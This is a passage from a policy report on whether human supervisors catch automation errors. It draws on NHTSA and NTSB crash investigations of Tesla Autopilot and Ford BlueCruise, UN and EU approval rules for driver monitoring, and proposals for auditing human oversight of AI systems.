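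The sensor may warn a driver who is watching the road with one hand resting lightly on the wheel, and may not warn one who is gripping the wheel while reading a phone.

The NTSB investigated the fatal 2016 collision between a Tesla and a white truck near Williston, Florida. Its 2017 report found that Autopilot had been on for 37 minutes of the trip and that the car had detected the driver's hands on the wheel for 25 seconds of that time. The board concluded that steering-wheel torque was a poor measure of whether a driver was engaged, since people can touch the wheel without looking at the road. It asked Tesla and other carmakers to develop better ways of sensing engagement.

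In March 2018 a Tesla on Autopilot steered into a highway barrier in Mountain View, California, and its driver died. The NTSB found that a game on his phone had probably distracted him. The car had detected his hands on the wheel for 34 of the last 60 seconds before the crash, but for none of the last six. The board asked NHTSA to develop performance standards for driver monitoring and then require new cars with partial automation to meet them.

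Stronger evidence against steering-wheel torque as a measure of attention came from crashes into police cars, fire engines and road maintenance trucks. NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022) examines 16 collisions between Teslas on Autopilot and such vehicles. In the crashes with video, the scene would have been visible to the driver for an average of eight seconds before impact. In the eleven crashes with detailed data, every car recorded hands on the wheel, yet no driver took evasive action between two and five seconds before impact. Nine of these drivers had received no warning about their attention until the final minute before the crash, and four of those had received none since they last switched Autopilot on.

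In eleven crashes, drivers passed the car's test of attention, which checks for torque on the steering wheel, and then failed to notice a fire engine or something just as obvious. The crashes show that drivers can keep their hands on the wheel without paying enough attention to the road. They don't show how often the torque check is wrong, because drivers who braked in time may also have had their hands on the wheel.

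NHTSA also reviewed 191 crashes of many kinds and set aside 85 because of outside factors, such as another vehicle's actions, or inconclusive evidence. In about half of the remaining 106, the driver failed to intervene or intervened ineffectively. Of the 43 of these crashes with detailed logs, 37 showed the driver's hands on the wheel in the final second. That figure is weaker evidence against torque, since a driver who looks up in alarm will probably grab the wheel.

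### How NHTSA judged that drivers were not engaged

In June 2022 NHTSA upgraded its inquiry to an engineering analysis, EA22-002. The investigation covered about two million cars by the time the agency closed it in April 2024, according to NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024).

NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) explains how the agency chose and sorted the crashes. It began with 956 in which Autopilot was initially alleged to be in use. For the 446 from January 2018 to August 2022, investigators examined video, data logs and the cars' crash recorders. For the other 510, reported over the following year, they relied mainly on Tesla's descriptions and had video and logs for only some.

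| What investigators concluded | Crashes |
|---|---|
| The front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, object or person in its path | 211 |
| The car lost grip, for example on a wet road | 145 |
| The driver seems to have switched off automatic steering by accident | 111 |
| The car was using a test version of Tesla's Full Self-Driving | 75 |
| Another vehicle was at fault | 165 |
| The evidence was inconclusive | 131 |
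| Autopilot was unrelated or not fully engaged | 81 |
| Other | 37 |

The 211 frontal crashes, in which 14 people died, are the most informative about supervision. In 109 of the 143 frontal crashes they examined in detail, investigators could measure how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver. It was visible for at least five seconds in 59 crashes, including 19 in which it was visible for ten seconds or more. It was visible for between two and five seconds in another 42, and for less than two seconds in only 8.

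Five seconds is usually enough time to stop before hitting an obstacle. At 70 miles an hour, a car covers about 156 metres in that time. A driver who took 1.5 seconds to react and then braked hard on a dry road would stop in about 117 metres. With only two seconds, the same driver could not stop in time but might swerve, or at least hit the obstacle at a lower speed.

In logs from 135 incidents, 82 per cent of drivers did not brake or began braking less than a second before impact, and 78 per cent did not steer or steered equally late. In a fatal crash in Virginia in July 2023, a Tesla travelling at highway speed hit the side of a tractor-trailer turning across its path. The agency judged that an attentive driver would have seen the trailer in time to avoid it.

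Investigators knew a collision was coming when they watched each video, which may have made the hazards look more obvious than they were. But a margin of five or ten seconds is large enough to allow for that kind of error, and the braking and steering logs don't depend on anyone's judgement.

In 111 crashes, the driver seems to have switched off the automatic steering by accident. A firm enough tug on the wheel turned it off but left the cruise control on, so the car kept its speed while nobody steered. Of the 55 such crashes examined in detail, 43 happened less than five seconds after the tug. An overseer who intervenes also has to know which tasks the system has stopped doing.

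NHTSA then compared Autopilot with rival systems. The other systems it tested let drivers adjust the steering and then resumed by themselves. Autopilot resisted the driver's adjustments and switched its steering off if the driver persisted, which could discourage people from taking part in the driving. The agency also thought the name "Autopilot" encouraged too much trust. It called Tesla an industry outlier because Tesla combined weak checks on driver engagement with a system that people could use in a wide range of conditions.

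The agency had written in 2022 that misuse does not rule out a defect, particularly if the manufacturer could have foreseen the misuse from the design. It had therefore already rejected the defence that drivers broke Tesla's rules by ignoring manuals that told them to pay attention. The agency based its case on its findings that drivers had stopped supervising and that they had done so while satisfying Tesla's own checks.

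### The recall and the check on its remedy

Tesla filed recall 23V-838 on 12 December 2023. Its defect notice conceded that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse", although the company disagreed with the agency's findings, as Electrek's *Tesla Autopilot is again under NHTSA investigation after doubts over recall remedy* (2024) reports. The remedy was a software update in five parts, which NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) sets out:

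- an optional setting that starts Autopilot with one pull of the stalk, and makes an accidental tug on the wheel cancel the cruise control as well as the steering;
- stricter attention checks near traffic lights and similar controls on ordinary roads;
- closer monitoring just after the driver switches Autopilot on;
- a one-week suspension for drivers whom the system repeatedly forces off Autopilot for inattention;
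- larger warnings, placed higher on the screen in two models.

By January 2026 Tesla had installed the update on 2,007,492 of 2,031,220 cars, or almost 99 per cent, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). That is an excellent completion rate for a recall, but it does not show that drivers pay more attention.

On 25 April 2024, within months of the recall, NHTSA closed the original case and opened a new query, RQ24-009, into whether the recall had worked. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) cites 20 crashes of updated cars and some preliminary tests. Nine of the crashes were frontal, six involved a loss of grip, and five followed an accidental override of the steering.

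NHTSA compared cars with and without the update at its test centre, with the cabin camera covered, and found no difference in when the warnings began. The one-pull setting, meant to deal with accidental overrides, was off by default in cars already on the road, and drivers could change it while driving. Tesla had also changed the sensitivity of the closer monitoring since releasing it, so results from testing the first version might not apply to the one drivers now had.

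The 20 crashes show that the update did not prevent every crash of the kinds it targeted, but not whether it reduced them. To find that out, the agency asked Tesla for the miles driven each week with Autopilot on, separately for cars with and without the update. It also asked for the number of hands-on-wheel warnings and suspensions, and any estimate Tesla had made of how many crashes each change would prevent.

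Mileage data would help, but nine frontal crashes is a small number. If the count varies only by chance, nine crashes is compatible with a long-run average of about 4 to 17 over the same number of miles, at the 95 per cent confidence level. Even if the update halved the crash rate, the first few months of data might not have shown it.

It is unclear whether the agency has reached a conclusion. In August 2024 it gave Tesla until 4 September to supply the attachments to one answer (NHTSA, 2024). The answer concerned other updates that Tesla had released outside the recall, including one to reduce crashes on wet roads. A published finding on the remedy is hard to find, and as of October 2026 there is no good public basis for saying whether the recall worked.

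The agency is separately investigating Tesla's more ambitious Full Self-Driving system, which the recall query does not cover. In March 2026 it upgraded that investigation to an engineering analysis of about 3.2 million vehicles, according to CNA's *US regulator ends probe into Tesla's 'actually smart summon' feature*.

### Watching the eyes instead of the hands

A camera pointed at the driver's face measures something closer to attention than steering-wheel torque does. When Ford's BlueCruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain mapped highways, it relies on a camera on top of the steering column to track their eyes and head. The car warns drivers who look away from the road for five continuous seconds.

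Two fatal crashes in early 2024 exposed weaknesses in this check. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) describes both. On 24 February, a Ford Mustang Mach-E travelling at about 75 miles an hour in San Antonio hit a Honda stopped in the middle lane of a highway, and the Honda's driver died. Eight days later, in Philadelphia, another Mach-E travelling at 72 miles an hour in a work zone with a limit of 45 hit a stationary car and pushed it into a second. The drivers of both struck cars died. The recorders in both Fords showed no braking or steering before impact, by the driver or by the car.

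In San Antonio, the driver directly ahead of the Ford had avoided the Honda by changing lanes quickly. In Philadelphia, the driver ahead also avoided the stopped cars but then lost control and hit the barriers, so that hazard was probably harder to escape, even for an attentive driver.

The San Antonio driver had been looking repeatedly at the car's central screen, probably at the navigation. A brief glance at the road was enough to reset the five-second timer. If half a second counts as a glance, a driver could look away for four seconds, glance up for half a second and start again. Her eyes would be off the road 89 per cent of the time without triggering a warning, and at 75 miles an hour the car would travel about 134 metres each time she looked away.

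The driver in Philadelphia was probably using her phone. She was also impaired by alcohol, and cannabis may have worsened her impairment, which Ford's camera was not designed to detect. NTSB investigators tested a similar system with a stand-in driver who held a phone upright, straight ahead. The system could not distinguish looking at the road from looking at an object in the same direction, so a driver could read messages in that position and appear attentive.

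The cars' other systems offered little backup. Above 65 miles an hour, Ford's adaptive cruise control ignores stationary vehicles, because the company feared that it would mistake signs and bridges for cars and brake unnecessarily. Ford also told investigators that it would not expect the current generation of automatic emergency braking to react in conditions like these. The driver was therefore the main safeguard against a stopped car on a fast road, but the owner's manual did not disclose that the cruise control would ignore one.

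Ford told CNN that the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise" (Skores, 2026, *NTSB says ‘automation overreliance’ contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024*). Ford's statement is compatible with the board's criticisms, which concern how Ford designed the system rather than whether a part broke.

The board asked Ford to detect short distractions that add up over time, to distinguish drivers looking at a phone from those looking at the road, and to warn drivers with more than one kind of signal. It also asked NHTSA to require all new cars with partial automation to have driver monitoring that can minimise disengagement and misuse, much as it had after the Mountain View crash. To support the new request, it cited European and American consumer ratings that already include stricter tests. NHTSA is also investigating BlueCruise and has expanded that investigation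 to Mach-E cars from 2021 to 2024, according to The Truth About Cars' *NTSB, NHTSA Investigating Ford BlueCruise Fatal Crashes*.

### Drivers who obey the warnings

Better sensors and louder warnings may change what drivers do without making them better supervisors. In a 2024 study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by US insurers, 14 people drove a Tesla with Autopilot for a month. They learned to respond to the first reminder quickly enough to stop it from escalating. The institute took this as evidence that escalating reminders change behaviour, but warned that the drivers were not necessarily paying more attention.

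This makes the warning counts that NHTSA requested from Tesla hard to interpret. If hands-on-wheel warnings fell by half after the recall, drivers might have been watching the road more, or they might have learned to nudge the wheel just before each warning was due. Stricter checks could also increase the number of warnings even as drivers became more attentive.

Even drivers who look at the road can fail to act. Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, had 76 people supervise very reliable automation on a test track, then arranged for it not to respond to an obstacle, either a stationary car or a large bag. Reminders kept people's eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but 21 of the 76 (28 per cent) still hit the obstacle while looking at it. Telling people about the system's limits beforehand did not prevent this. The researchers concluded that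 these drivers saw the obstacle but did not realise they needed to act, because they expected the car to deal with it.

A perfect eye-tracking camera would have passed all 21 drivers, so the experiment identifies a failure that a camera aimed at the face can't detect. The 28 per cent figure should not be applied to ordinary traffic, because it comes from one track experiment with an unusually reliable system.

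### Miles driven and errors caught

Nearly all the evidence from investigations comes from crashes, so it can't be used to calculate how often drivers catch the automation's failures. Suppose 100 crashes in a year follow hazards that the automation failed to handle. If there were 10,000 such hazards, drivers caught 99 per cent of them, but if there were only 200, they caught half. An investigator who studied only the crashes would find the same inattentive drivers in either case.

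The crash counts are incomplete. NHTSA found that Tesla mostly received automatic data about crashes serious enough to set off an airbag or another explosive safety device, such as a seat-belt tensioner. Only 18 per cent of the crashes that US police reported in 2021 involved an airbag. A damaged antenna or a poor mobile signal could also stop a car from reporting. Most of the rival manufacturers that the agency questioned relied mainly on customers to report crashes, so they probably heard about fewer than Tesla did. A simple comparison of reports would have made Tesla look worse for collecting more data, so the agency looked at the circumstances of the crashes as well as their number.

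Tesla publishes figures for miles driven per crash, with and without Autopilot, but these typically count only crashes in which an airbag or other active restraint deployed. Drivers also tend to use partial automation on highways, where there are fewer crashes per mile than on city streets. A fair comparison would need similar roads, weather, cars and drivers. Even then, it would measure the safety of the car and driver together, so good automation with a sleepy supervisor could produce the same crash rate as poor automation with an alert one.

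US law does not require cars to record how their partial automation was working before a crash. After the Ford crashes, the NTSB recommended requiring such records, including whether the system was on, what warnings it gave and whether any part of it had failed. These records would help investigators reconstruct collisions, but they would leave out drivers who braked in time to avoid one.

To count those drivers, a carmaker could log each time someone braked or steered while the automation was on. Most of these interventions would have nothing to do with an error, since people also take over to leave the highway or let another car in. Reviewers would have to watch video of a random sample and judge what the car would have done if the driver had not intervened.

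## Approval tests for driver monitoring in vehicles

European and many other countries check a car's driver monitoring before the car can be sold, through a procedure called type approval. The carmaker must show an official authority that a new model meets the rules, and the approval then covers every car of that type. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own cars, and NHTSA intervenes afterwards, as it did with Tesla. Unlike crash investigations, type approval could provide evidence before a car is in use that drivers will catch the automation's errors. Whether it does depends on what the tests measure.

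Suppose the driver of a Level 2 car looks down at a phone just as the car fails to detect a stopped lorry. The driver will prevent the crash only if three things happen:

- the sensor recognises that the driver has looked away;
- the warning brings the driver's attention back to the road;
- the driver then sees the lorry, realises that the car will not brake, and acts in time.

If these steps succeed 95, 80 and 70 per cent of the time, each assuming that the one before has succeeded, the driver prevents the crash in about 53 per cent of cases (0.95 × 0.80 × 0.70). Improving the sensor from 95 to 99 per cent would raise the total only to 55 per cent, while improving drivers' success from 70 to 90 per cent would raise it to 68. A carmaker could truthfully advertise that its monitoring works 95 per cent of the time even if distracted drivers miss almost half of the car's errors.

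The sensor is also much easier to test than the other two, because an engineer can look at the glove box when asked. Tests that depend on surprise are harder to run, since people can't be surprised on request.

### UN Regulation 171

The main rules for partial automation are in the UN Economic Commission for Europe's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024). They came into force in September 2024 and apply to "driver control assistance systems", the UN's name for Level 2. By 2025, 61 parties to the underlying UN agreement applied the regulation, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2025), a website that tracks vehicle rules. The agreement provides for countries to recognise each other's approvals, so a carmaker does not need a separate approval in each one.

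To get approval, the manufacturer sends the authority a representative car and a file on the system's design. The authority, or a test laboratory acting for it, audits the file, runs or witnesses track tests, and assesses the car in traffic. If the model meets the requirements, it receives an approval number and mark.

The regulation defines driver disengagement as "the system's determination" that the driver is currently unable to perceive, plan or decide safely and to intervene. Under this definition, a driver who stares at the road while thinking about something else counts as disengaged only if the system determines that she is. According to the regulation's introduction, current monitoring cannot directly assess cognitive disengagement.

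In practice the car checks the hands and the eyes. Drivers count as disengaged if they take their hands off the wheel, or if their gaze or head turns away from every area relevant to driving at that moment. The manufacturer specifies those areas, but may not include the dashboard or instrument panel. Above 10 km/h, the car must respond within these limits if the driver stays disengaged:

| What the car must do | Latest time after the eyes leave the road | Latest time after the hands leave the wheel |
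|---|---|---|
| Give a first warning | 5 seconds | 5 seconds, or 10 if the car confirms that the driver is watching the road |
| Strengthen it with sound or vibration | 8 seconds | 15 or 20 seconds |
| Tell the driver to take over the steering at once | 13 seconds | – |
| Begin to bring the car to a safe stop | 18 seconds | 25 or 30 seconds |

At 130 km/h, a car travels about 180 metres after the driver looks away before the first eyes-on warning is due, and about 650 metres before it must begin to stop. If inattention triggers more than one such stop, the driver must not be able to switch the system on again until the car is restarted.

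A driver who looks away counts as engaged again once she has looked back for a period that suits the situation and lasts at least 0.2 seconds. If 0.2 seconds were always enough, a driver could keep resetting the timer with brief glances, as in the San Antonio crash, and have her eyes off the road 96 per cent of the time. The regulation requires manufacturers to have a strategy against repeated short glances, such as a longer reset time or an immediate warning, but sets no limit on the total time a driver may look away. Protection against this behaviour therefore depends on each manufacturer's strategy and how strictly the authority judges it.

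### What the authority sees and tests

The manufacturer's file must include "evidence of effectiveness of driver disengagement monitoring and warning strategy". This wording covers both the sensor and the warning, and a strict authority could use it to demand trials with ordinary drivers. But the regulation does not specify how many drivers to test, which outcome to measure or what result is good enough. A manufacturer might submit data on how quickly drivers look back at the road after a warning, or only on how reliably the camera tracks their eyes.

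The authority must also check that the monitoring and warnings work effectively in "a number of scenarios" of its choice. It must do the same for situations where the driver has to control the car at the limits of the system's abilities, such as when an object is hard to detect. This is the closest the regulation comes to testing whether drivers catch errors. The regulation defines controllability as a measure of the probability that harm can be avoided in a hazardous situation, but it sets no minimum probability and does not require the authority to test with drivers who don't know what is coming.

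The track tests are much more specific about the car. They include a stationary vehicle, a pedestrian stepping into the road and another car cutting in. In most of these tests, the manufacturer declares the maximum speed at which the system can avoid a collision without the driver's help, and the tester does not correct the steering. This is a sensible way to find out what the automation can do, but it deliberately leaves out the driver's oversight.

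The regulation also sets a numerical standard for the car but not for the driver. A system counts as having a declared ability only if it succeeds in at least 90 per cent of the corresponding tests, and the manufacturer supplies the evidence for this. The authority runs each basic test twice and, if one run fails, repeats it once. A car that succeeded 70 per cent of the time would still get the two successes it needs about 78 per cent of the time, so the authority's own runs add little precision and much depends on the manufacturer's data.

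The final stage is a drive on public roads, which excludes safety-critical situations. The authority can watch the system handle sharp bends and changing speed limits, but it learns almost nothing about how a driver would respond to a dangerous failure.

### What manufacturers report after approval

A manufacturer must notify the authority as soon as practical when it learns of a serious collision in which the system was on or had been on in the previous five seconds. A collision is serious if someone needed medical help or if it set off an airbag or a similar device. The manufacturer must then investigate whether the system was involved. If the car needs a remedy, the authority informs its counterparts in other countries.

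At least once a year, the manufacturer also reports:

- the serious collisions it knows about;
- the number of equipped vehicles and the distance they covered with the system active or ready for use;
- how often cars began an emergency stop because the driver did not respond;
- how often the system switched itself off, and why;
- the share of the distance driven with a set speed above the limit the car had identified.

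These figures give authorities the mileage data that NHTSA had to request from Tesla. Each emergency stop also follows a series of warnings that failed, but the list doesn't include the total number of warnings, so authorities can't calculate how often warnings fail. For a fleet with 500 emergency stops, the failure rate would be 5 per cent with 10,000 warning sequences and 0.05 per cent with a million. The list also omits occasions when a driver braked or steered in time to correct the system. An authority can request more data only with the manufacturer's agreement.

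It is also unclear how long some of these duties last, since cars may stay on the road for many years after their model goes out of production. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Germany asked the UN working party on automated vehicles in May 2026 what the legal basis is for duties that continue after production ends, and what happens if the manufacturer no longer exists.

### Hands-off driving and the 2026 proposals

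The original regulation left its paragraphs on hands-off driving blank. A later version, the 01 series, lets a car on a highway omit the request to put hands on the wheel. A proposed supplement would extend this to "highway-like roads" at up to 130 km/h. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026) describes these as roads with at least two lanes, a speed limit of at least 80 km/h, a barrier between directions, and no junctions or pedestrian crossings at road level.

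A more ambitious draft, the 02 series, covers manoeuvres that the car itself starts, both away from highways and while the driver's hands are off the wheel. GlobalAutoRegs records that Norway welcomed the draft's stronger provisions on driver monitoring but objected that the changes could bring assistance too close to automated driving. This worry is reasonable, because hands-off driving removes one of the two signs of engagement that the car checks, so monitoring depends mostly on the camera just when drivers have less to do.

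The working party approved the 02 series and sent it to the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, which adopts UN vehicle rules, for its June 2026 session. *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026), a report by the Emirati news agency WAM, states that the session amended roughly 90 UN regulations. It doesn't list them, so adoption of the 02 series is plausible but unconfirmed.

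GlobalAutoRegs reports that in April 2026 the task force responsible for Regulation 171 proposed changes to the original text that would clarify how cars detect disengagement and judge visual engagement, and would define "evidence". The working party issued a revised text on 22 May. As of October 2026, there is no clear public record that the World Forum has adopted it.

A definition of "evidence" could affect how strict the regulation is, because the regulation requires evidence that monitoring and warnings are effective. Manufacturers could rely on engineering arguments if the definition allowed any documented analysis, but the requirement would be much more demanding if the definition called for results from representative drivers, even with no new test in the regulation. The task force has also asked for feedback on how the existing provisions work in practice, and has paused its activities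 until it receives concrete proposals.

### Testing drowsiness warnings with people

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1341* (2021) requires manufacturers to validate drowsiness warning systems with human participants. The Commission reasoned that no machine could fully reproduce a drowsy driver. The EU's rules on these systems apply to motor vehicles that can travel faster than 70 km/h, with or without partial automation. The system must look for signs of sleepiness in how the vehicle moves or the driver steers, such as drifting within the lane or making fewer small corrections and more large ones.

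The test needs at least ten participants who had no part in developing the system. They drive in a simulator, or on a real road with a safety backup such as a second driver with a separate set of pedals. Once they start to feel sleepy, they rate themselves about every five minutes on the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale, which runs from 1 (extremely alert) to 9 (fighting sleep). The system must warn them by level 8, which means sleepy and making some effort to stay awake.

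A warning counts as correct if the driver's drowsiness rating just before or after it is 7 or higher. If the rating reaches 8 without a warning, the test usually continues for another interval. A second rating of 8 or 9 confirms a miss. If the rating falls to 7, the manufacturer records an outlier, and if it falls below 7, the results of that drive don't count. Manufacturers may also measure drowsiness by brain activity, eyelid closure or the judgement of at least three sleep experts watching video, if they can show that the method is equivalent.

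The manufacturer calculates the share of each participant's drowsy episodes that the system caught, then averages these shares. The system passes if the average is above 40 per cent or if a statistical lower bound is above 20 per cent. The second option favours systems that work about equally well for everyone. The two thresholds fall to 35 and 17.5 per cent for tests on open roads. The Commission set all these thresholds at a level it considered realistic for immature technology that measures sleepiness indirectly.

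A system can therefore miss more than half of drowsy episodes and still pass. Some worse systems can also pass because the sample is small. If each of ten participants has one drowsy episode, a system needs to catch five in a simulator or four on an open road to pass. A system that catches only 30 per cent in the long run would pass by luck about 15 per cent of the time in the simulator and 35 per cent on the road.

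The rules include some safeguards against selective reporting. A manufacturer can't drop a participant simply because the system missed that person's drowsiness, and must document any data it discards. The laboratory may inspect the raw data. It also runs its own test, but follows a protocol the manufacturer proposes. The system passes as soon as it gives a warning, and the laboratory may repeat a failed test twice. A system that responded only half the time would therefore have an 87.5 per cent chance of passing within three attempts.

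The approval test sets no limit on false warnings. The regulation defines a false positive and requires designers to minimise errors, but the acceptance criteria use only the share of drowsy episodes that the system detects. A system that warned every driver every few minutes would score 100 per cent. Drivers can switch the warnings off until they next start the car, so frequent false warnings could prompt them to do so and leave them unprotected when they become drowsy.

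The test also doesn't measure whether warnings wake drivers up, because the Commission recommends muting them during validation. A warning might change how sleepy the participant is before the next rating, so muting is good practice for testing the sensor.

When a partially automated car steers itself, steering and lane position are no longer much use for judging how sleepy the driver is. Regulation 171 separately requires a way of checking for disengagement after a long period without input from the driver. It mentions drowsiness detection as an example, but doesn't set a test with ten participants or a pass rate.

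### Testing distraction warnings

The EU's distraction rule, Regulation 2023/2590, covers drivers who look down. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/...* (2023) divide the driver's view into areas. The area that triggers warnings lies more than 30 degrees below eye level and excludes the windscreen, the windows and a 10-degree margin around them. At 50 km/h or more, the car must warn a driver who looks into this area for 3.5 seconds. Between 20 and 50 km/h, the limit is 6 seconds. Manufacturers can add up to 1.5 seconds in difficult conditions they have declared.

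The laboratory's spot check needs only one test driver. By default, the driver has no glasses, hat, mask or facial hair other than eyebrows, although the manufacturer may agree to a harder test. The driver looks at up to 14 places, including each knee, the glove box and the infotainment screen, once at low speed and once at higher speed. It counts as a miss if the system has not warned the driver within 4 seconds at the higher speed or 6.5 seconds at the lower speed. Both limits include a half-second allowance for measurement error.

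After a miss, the laboratory repeats that part of the test up to twice, and the system fails only if it misses both repeats. If all 14 places are present, the test covers 28 combinations of place and speed. A system that missed one look in five at random would pass about 80 per cent of the time. Real misses are probably less random, since a camera that cannot see the driver's eyes at a certain angle is likely to fail every time. The test is therefore better at finding blind spots than at measuring how often the system works.

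The manufacturer must also provide results from repeated tests with human drivers and explain why those drivers represent the people who will use the car. Unlike the drowsiness rule, this one sets no minimum number of participants and no pass rate. It again sets no numerical limit on false warnings. Designers must minimise them, but the spot check includes no period of attentive driving in which a warning would count against the system.

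The warning area also doesn't cover every kind of distraction. The rule doesn't require a warning when a driver reads a phone held up in front of the windscreen, because the driver is looking in an approved direction. NTSB investigators found the same weakness in a system similar to Ford's.

The distraction warning may switch itself off while partial automation is active, provided that the automation has suitable monitoring of its own. This matters for oversight because a driver who relies on the car to steer may have to wait 5 seconds for a warning under Regulation 171, while one who steers for herself at motorway speed must get a warning after 3.5 seconds of looking down.

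The difference between a warning after 3.5 seconds and one after 5 can decide whether a driver is able to stop in time. NHTSA examined video of crashes into emergency vehicles and found that the scene would have been visible for an average of eight seconds before impact. If a driver travelling at 70 miles an hour looked down as the scene came into view, a warning after 5 seconds would leave about 94 metres, less than the roughly 117 metres needed to react and stop. A warning after 3.5 seconds would leave about 141 metres, which is enough.

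In March 2026, the World Forum adopted UN versions of both EU rules, by 35 votes to none, as UN Regulations 182 and 183 (GlobalAutoRegs, *Driver Drowsiness and Attention Warning (DDAW) System*, 2026; GlobalAutoRegs, *Advanced Driver Distraction Warning (ADDW) systems*, 2026). Countries that apply them will gain warnings that many older cars lack. If the test procedures carried over unchanged, those countries will also inherit the low pass mark for drowsiness and the lack of a limit on false warnings.

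### Consumer ratings

Two consumer rating schemes are stricter than the law in some respects. Neither can keep a car off the market, but both publish their results, which gives carmakers a reason to do better than the legal minimum.

Euro NCAP, the European programme that awards new cars up to five stars, assesses driver monitoring using a dossier of performance evidence from the manufacturer, backed by spot checks. The dossier must cover differences between drivers, such as age, height and skin tone, and complications such as eyewear. The assessment also includes repeated short glances away from the road, for which Regulation 171 lets the manufacturer set the limit.

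The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety relies more on its own tests, in which staff stage inattention in the car and record how the car responds. The institute looks for monitoring of both eyes and hands, warnings that escalate quickly, a car that slows down if the driver doesn't respond, and a lockout for persistent misuse. In its first ratings, in March 2024, it judged 11 of 14 systems poor, two marginal and one acceptable. Tesla's Autopilot and Ford's BlueCruise were among those rated poor.

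A dossier can cover far more drivers than a few days of testing, but the manufacturer collects the data. The institute runs its tests independently, although its staff know when they are about to look away and what the car should do. Neither scheme measures how often ordinary drivers notice that the automation has made a mistake.

### Whether validated monitoring is evidence of effective oversight

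| Test | Does the sensor notice? | Does the warning restore attention? | Does the driver then catch the error in time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 171 | Tested, without a set pass rate | The manufacturer must give evidence, but the rule sets no measure | The authority checks whether the driver can control the car, but need not test ordinary drivers |
| EU drowsiness rule | Tested with at least ten people | Not tested | Not tested |
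| EU distraction rule | Spot-checked with at least one person | Not tested | Not tested |
| Euro NCAP | Assessed by dossier and spot checks | Not measured in ordinary drivers | Not measured in ordinary drivers |
| Insurance Institute for Highway Safety | Tested by its own staff | Not measured in ordinary drivers | Not measured in ordinary drivers |

"Validated driver monitoring" is therefore evidence that a car can recognise some visible signs of inattention. Because this does not show that oversight is effective, a carmaker that had only this evidence would not meet an effectiveness-based duty. Even perfect results for the sensor and the warning would not cover drivers who watch the road and still fail to act, as some did in the test-track experiment by Victor and colleagues.

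Approval tests are still worth having. A car that cannot detect when its driver has looked away is unlikely to correct the problem, and an authority can discover this in a test before anyone is hurt. Regulation 171 already lets authorities go further, because they choose the scenarios in which to check whether a driver can control the car.

An authority could, for example, ask ordinary drivers to supervise the system on a closed track until it fails to respond to a soft dummy car, and count how many avoid hitting the dummy. As in a test with planted errors, 29 successes and no collisions would support a claim that at least 90 per cent of drivers would avoid it. Here each success would have to come from a different driver, because someone who has seen the system fail once will expect it to fail again.

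## How a duty to prove effective oversight could be written, audited and enforced

A law that covers caseworkers, recruiters and doctors first has to define what counts as catching an error, because the result is less clear-cut than on a test track, where a driver either hits the dummy car or avoids it. In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum compare two ways to test whether oversight complies with the law: a simple checklist and an experiment with the overseers.

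### Checklists and empirical tests

A checklist turns the wording of Article 14 into items an auditor can tick off. Langer, Lazar and Baum give examples: overseers know that they tend to trust the system too much, they have had adequate training, and there is a stop button. This approach is quick and cheap, but drafters could always add another item, such as the skills overseers need or the longest time they may spend on the task.

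In an empirical test, overseers work with the system for a set period, and the tester measures whether they notice wrong outputs, intervene when necessary and override the system correctly. Researchers could also compare several designs to see which helps overseers most. This testing costs much more because people trained in psychology or human-computer interaction have to plan the studies and interpret the results. One study may not be enough, and its findings may not hold in another workplace.

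Langer, Lazar and Baum suggest combining a checklist with an empirical test, to be used where the checklist gives no clear answer. This would save money but overlook some of the most worrying cases, because a hospital could tick every item and still have radiologists who follow an AI system's wrong suggestions. A checklist is better evidence that oversight fails than that it works. An auditor needs no experiment to conclude that reviewers can't correct errors if they have no power to reject an output. But confirming that they have this power doesn't show how well they use it, so high-stakes uses need the empirical test even after a perfect checklist.

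Some cheaper measurements could help a regulator decide whom to test first. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI models that build and test software, pairs each condition for effective review with an indicator. For example, an auditor can check whether reviewers have enough time by comparing the median review time with the time available. To check their vigilance, the auditor tracks how many seeded faults they catch and compares their override rate with the machine's measured error rate. According to the paper, someone who never overrides a machine known to make errors is not reviewing. That is too harsh when few errors are expected. If one output in 1,000 is wrong, a perfect reviewer who checks 100 outputs will find nothing to override about 90 per cent of the time.

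In *Challenges of Human Oversight*, Langer, Dachselt and colleagues list metrics proposed by participants in the 2025 Dagstuhl seminar. These cover the organisation (such as cost), the overseers (knowledge, motivation and mental workload), the AI system (performance with and without oversight) and the tools that support overseers. Comparing performance with and without oversight comes closest to what an effectiveness-based duty needs, while the other metrics mostly help to explain a bad result. The seminar's legal working group concluded that any threshold for "sufficient" oversight requires a value judgement.

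The framework that grew out of the seminar includes a template that organisations use to record the system's known failures, who oversees it and with what authority, and how those people monitor, decide and intervene. Gaube and colleagues tried it on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, it exposed a risk that neither of two designated overseers would feel responsible. An auditor could use a completed template to decide what to test, but the template doesn't define what counts as a pass.

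### A precedent from cervical screening

US law has long required individual testing of the people who examine Pap smears, which are samples of cells from the cervix, for signs of cancer. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency in charge, recounts the history in *Medicare, Medicaid, and Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA) Program* (2009). In 1987 the Wall Street Journal blamed missed cancers on excessive workloads and poor quality control in laboratories. Congress responded with a law that requires regular tests of the people who read the slides, as far as practicable "under normal working conditions".

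US federal regulations, published online in the eCFR, require each slide reader to take a ten-slide test at least once a year and score at least 90 per cent. Anyone who fails must take another test within 45 days. After a second failure, the laboratory must retrain her and have all her new slides re-examined until she passes a 20-slide test. If she fails that too, she must stop reading slides and complete at least 35 hours of further education before she can return. A laboratory that neglects these duties can lose its permission to do the work and its payments from public health insurance.

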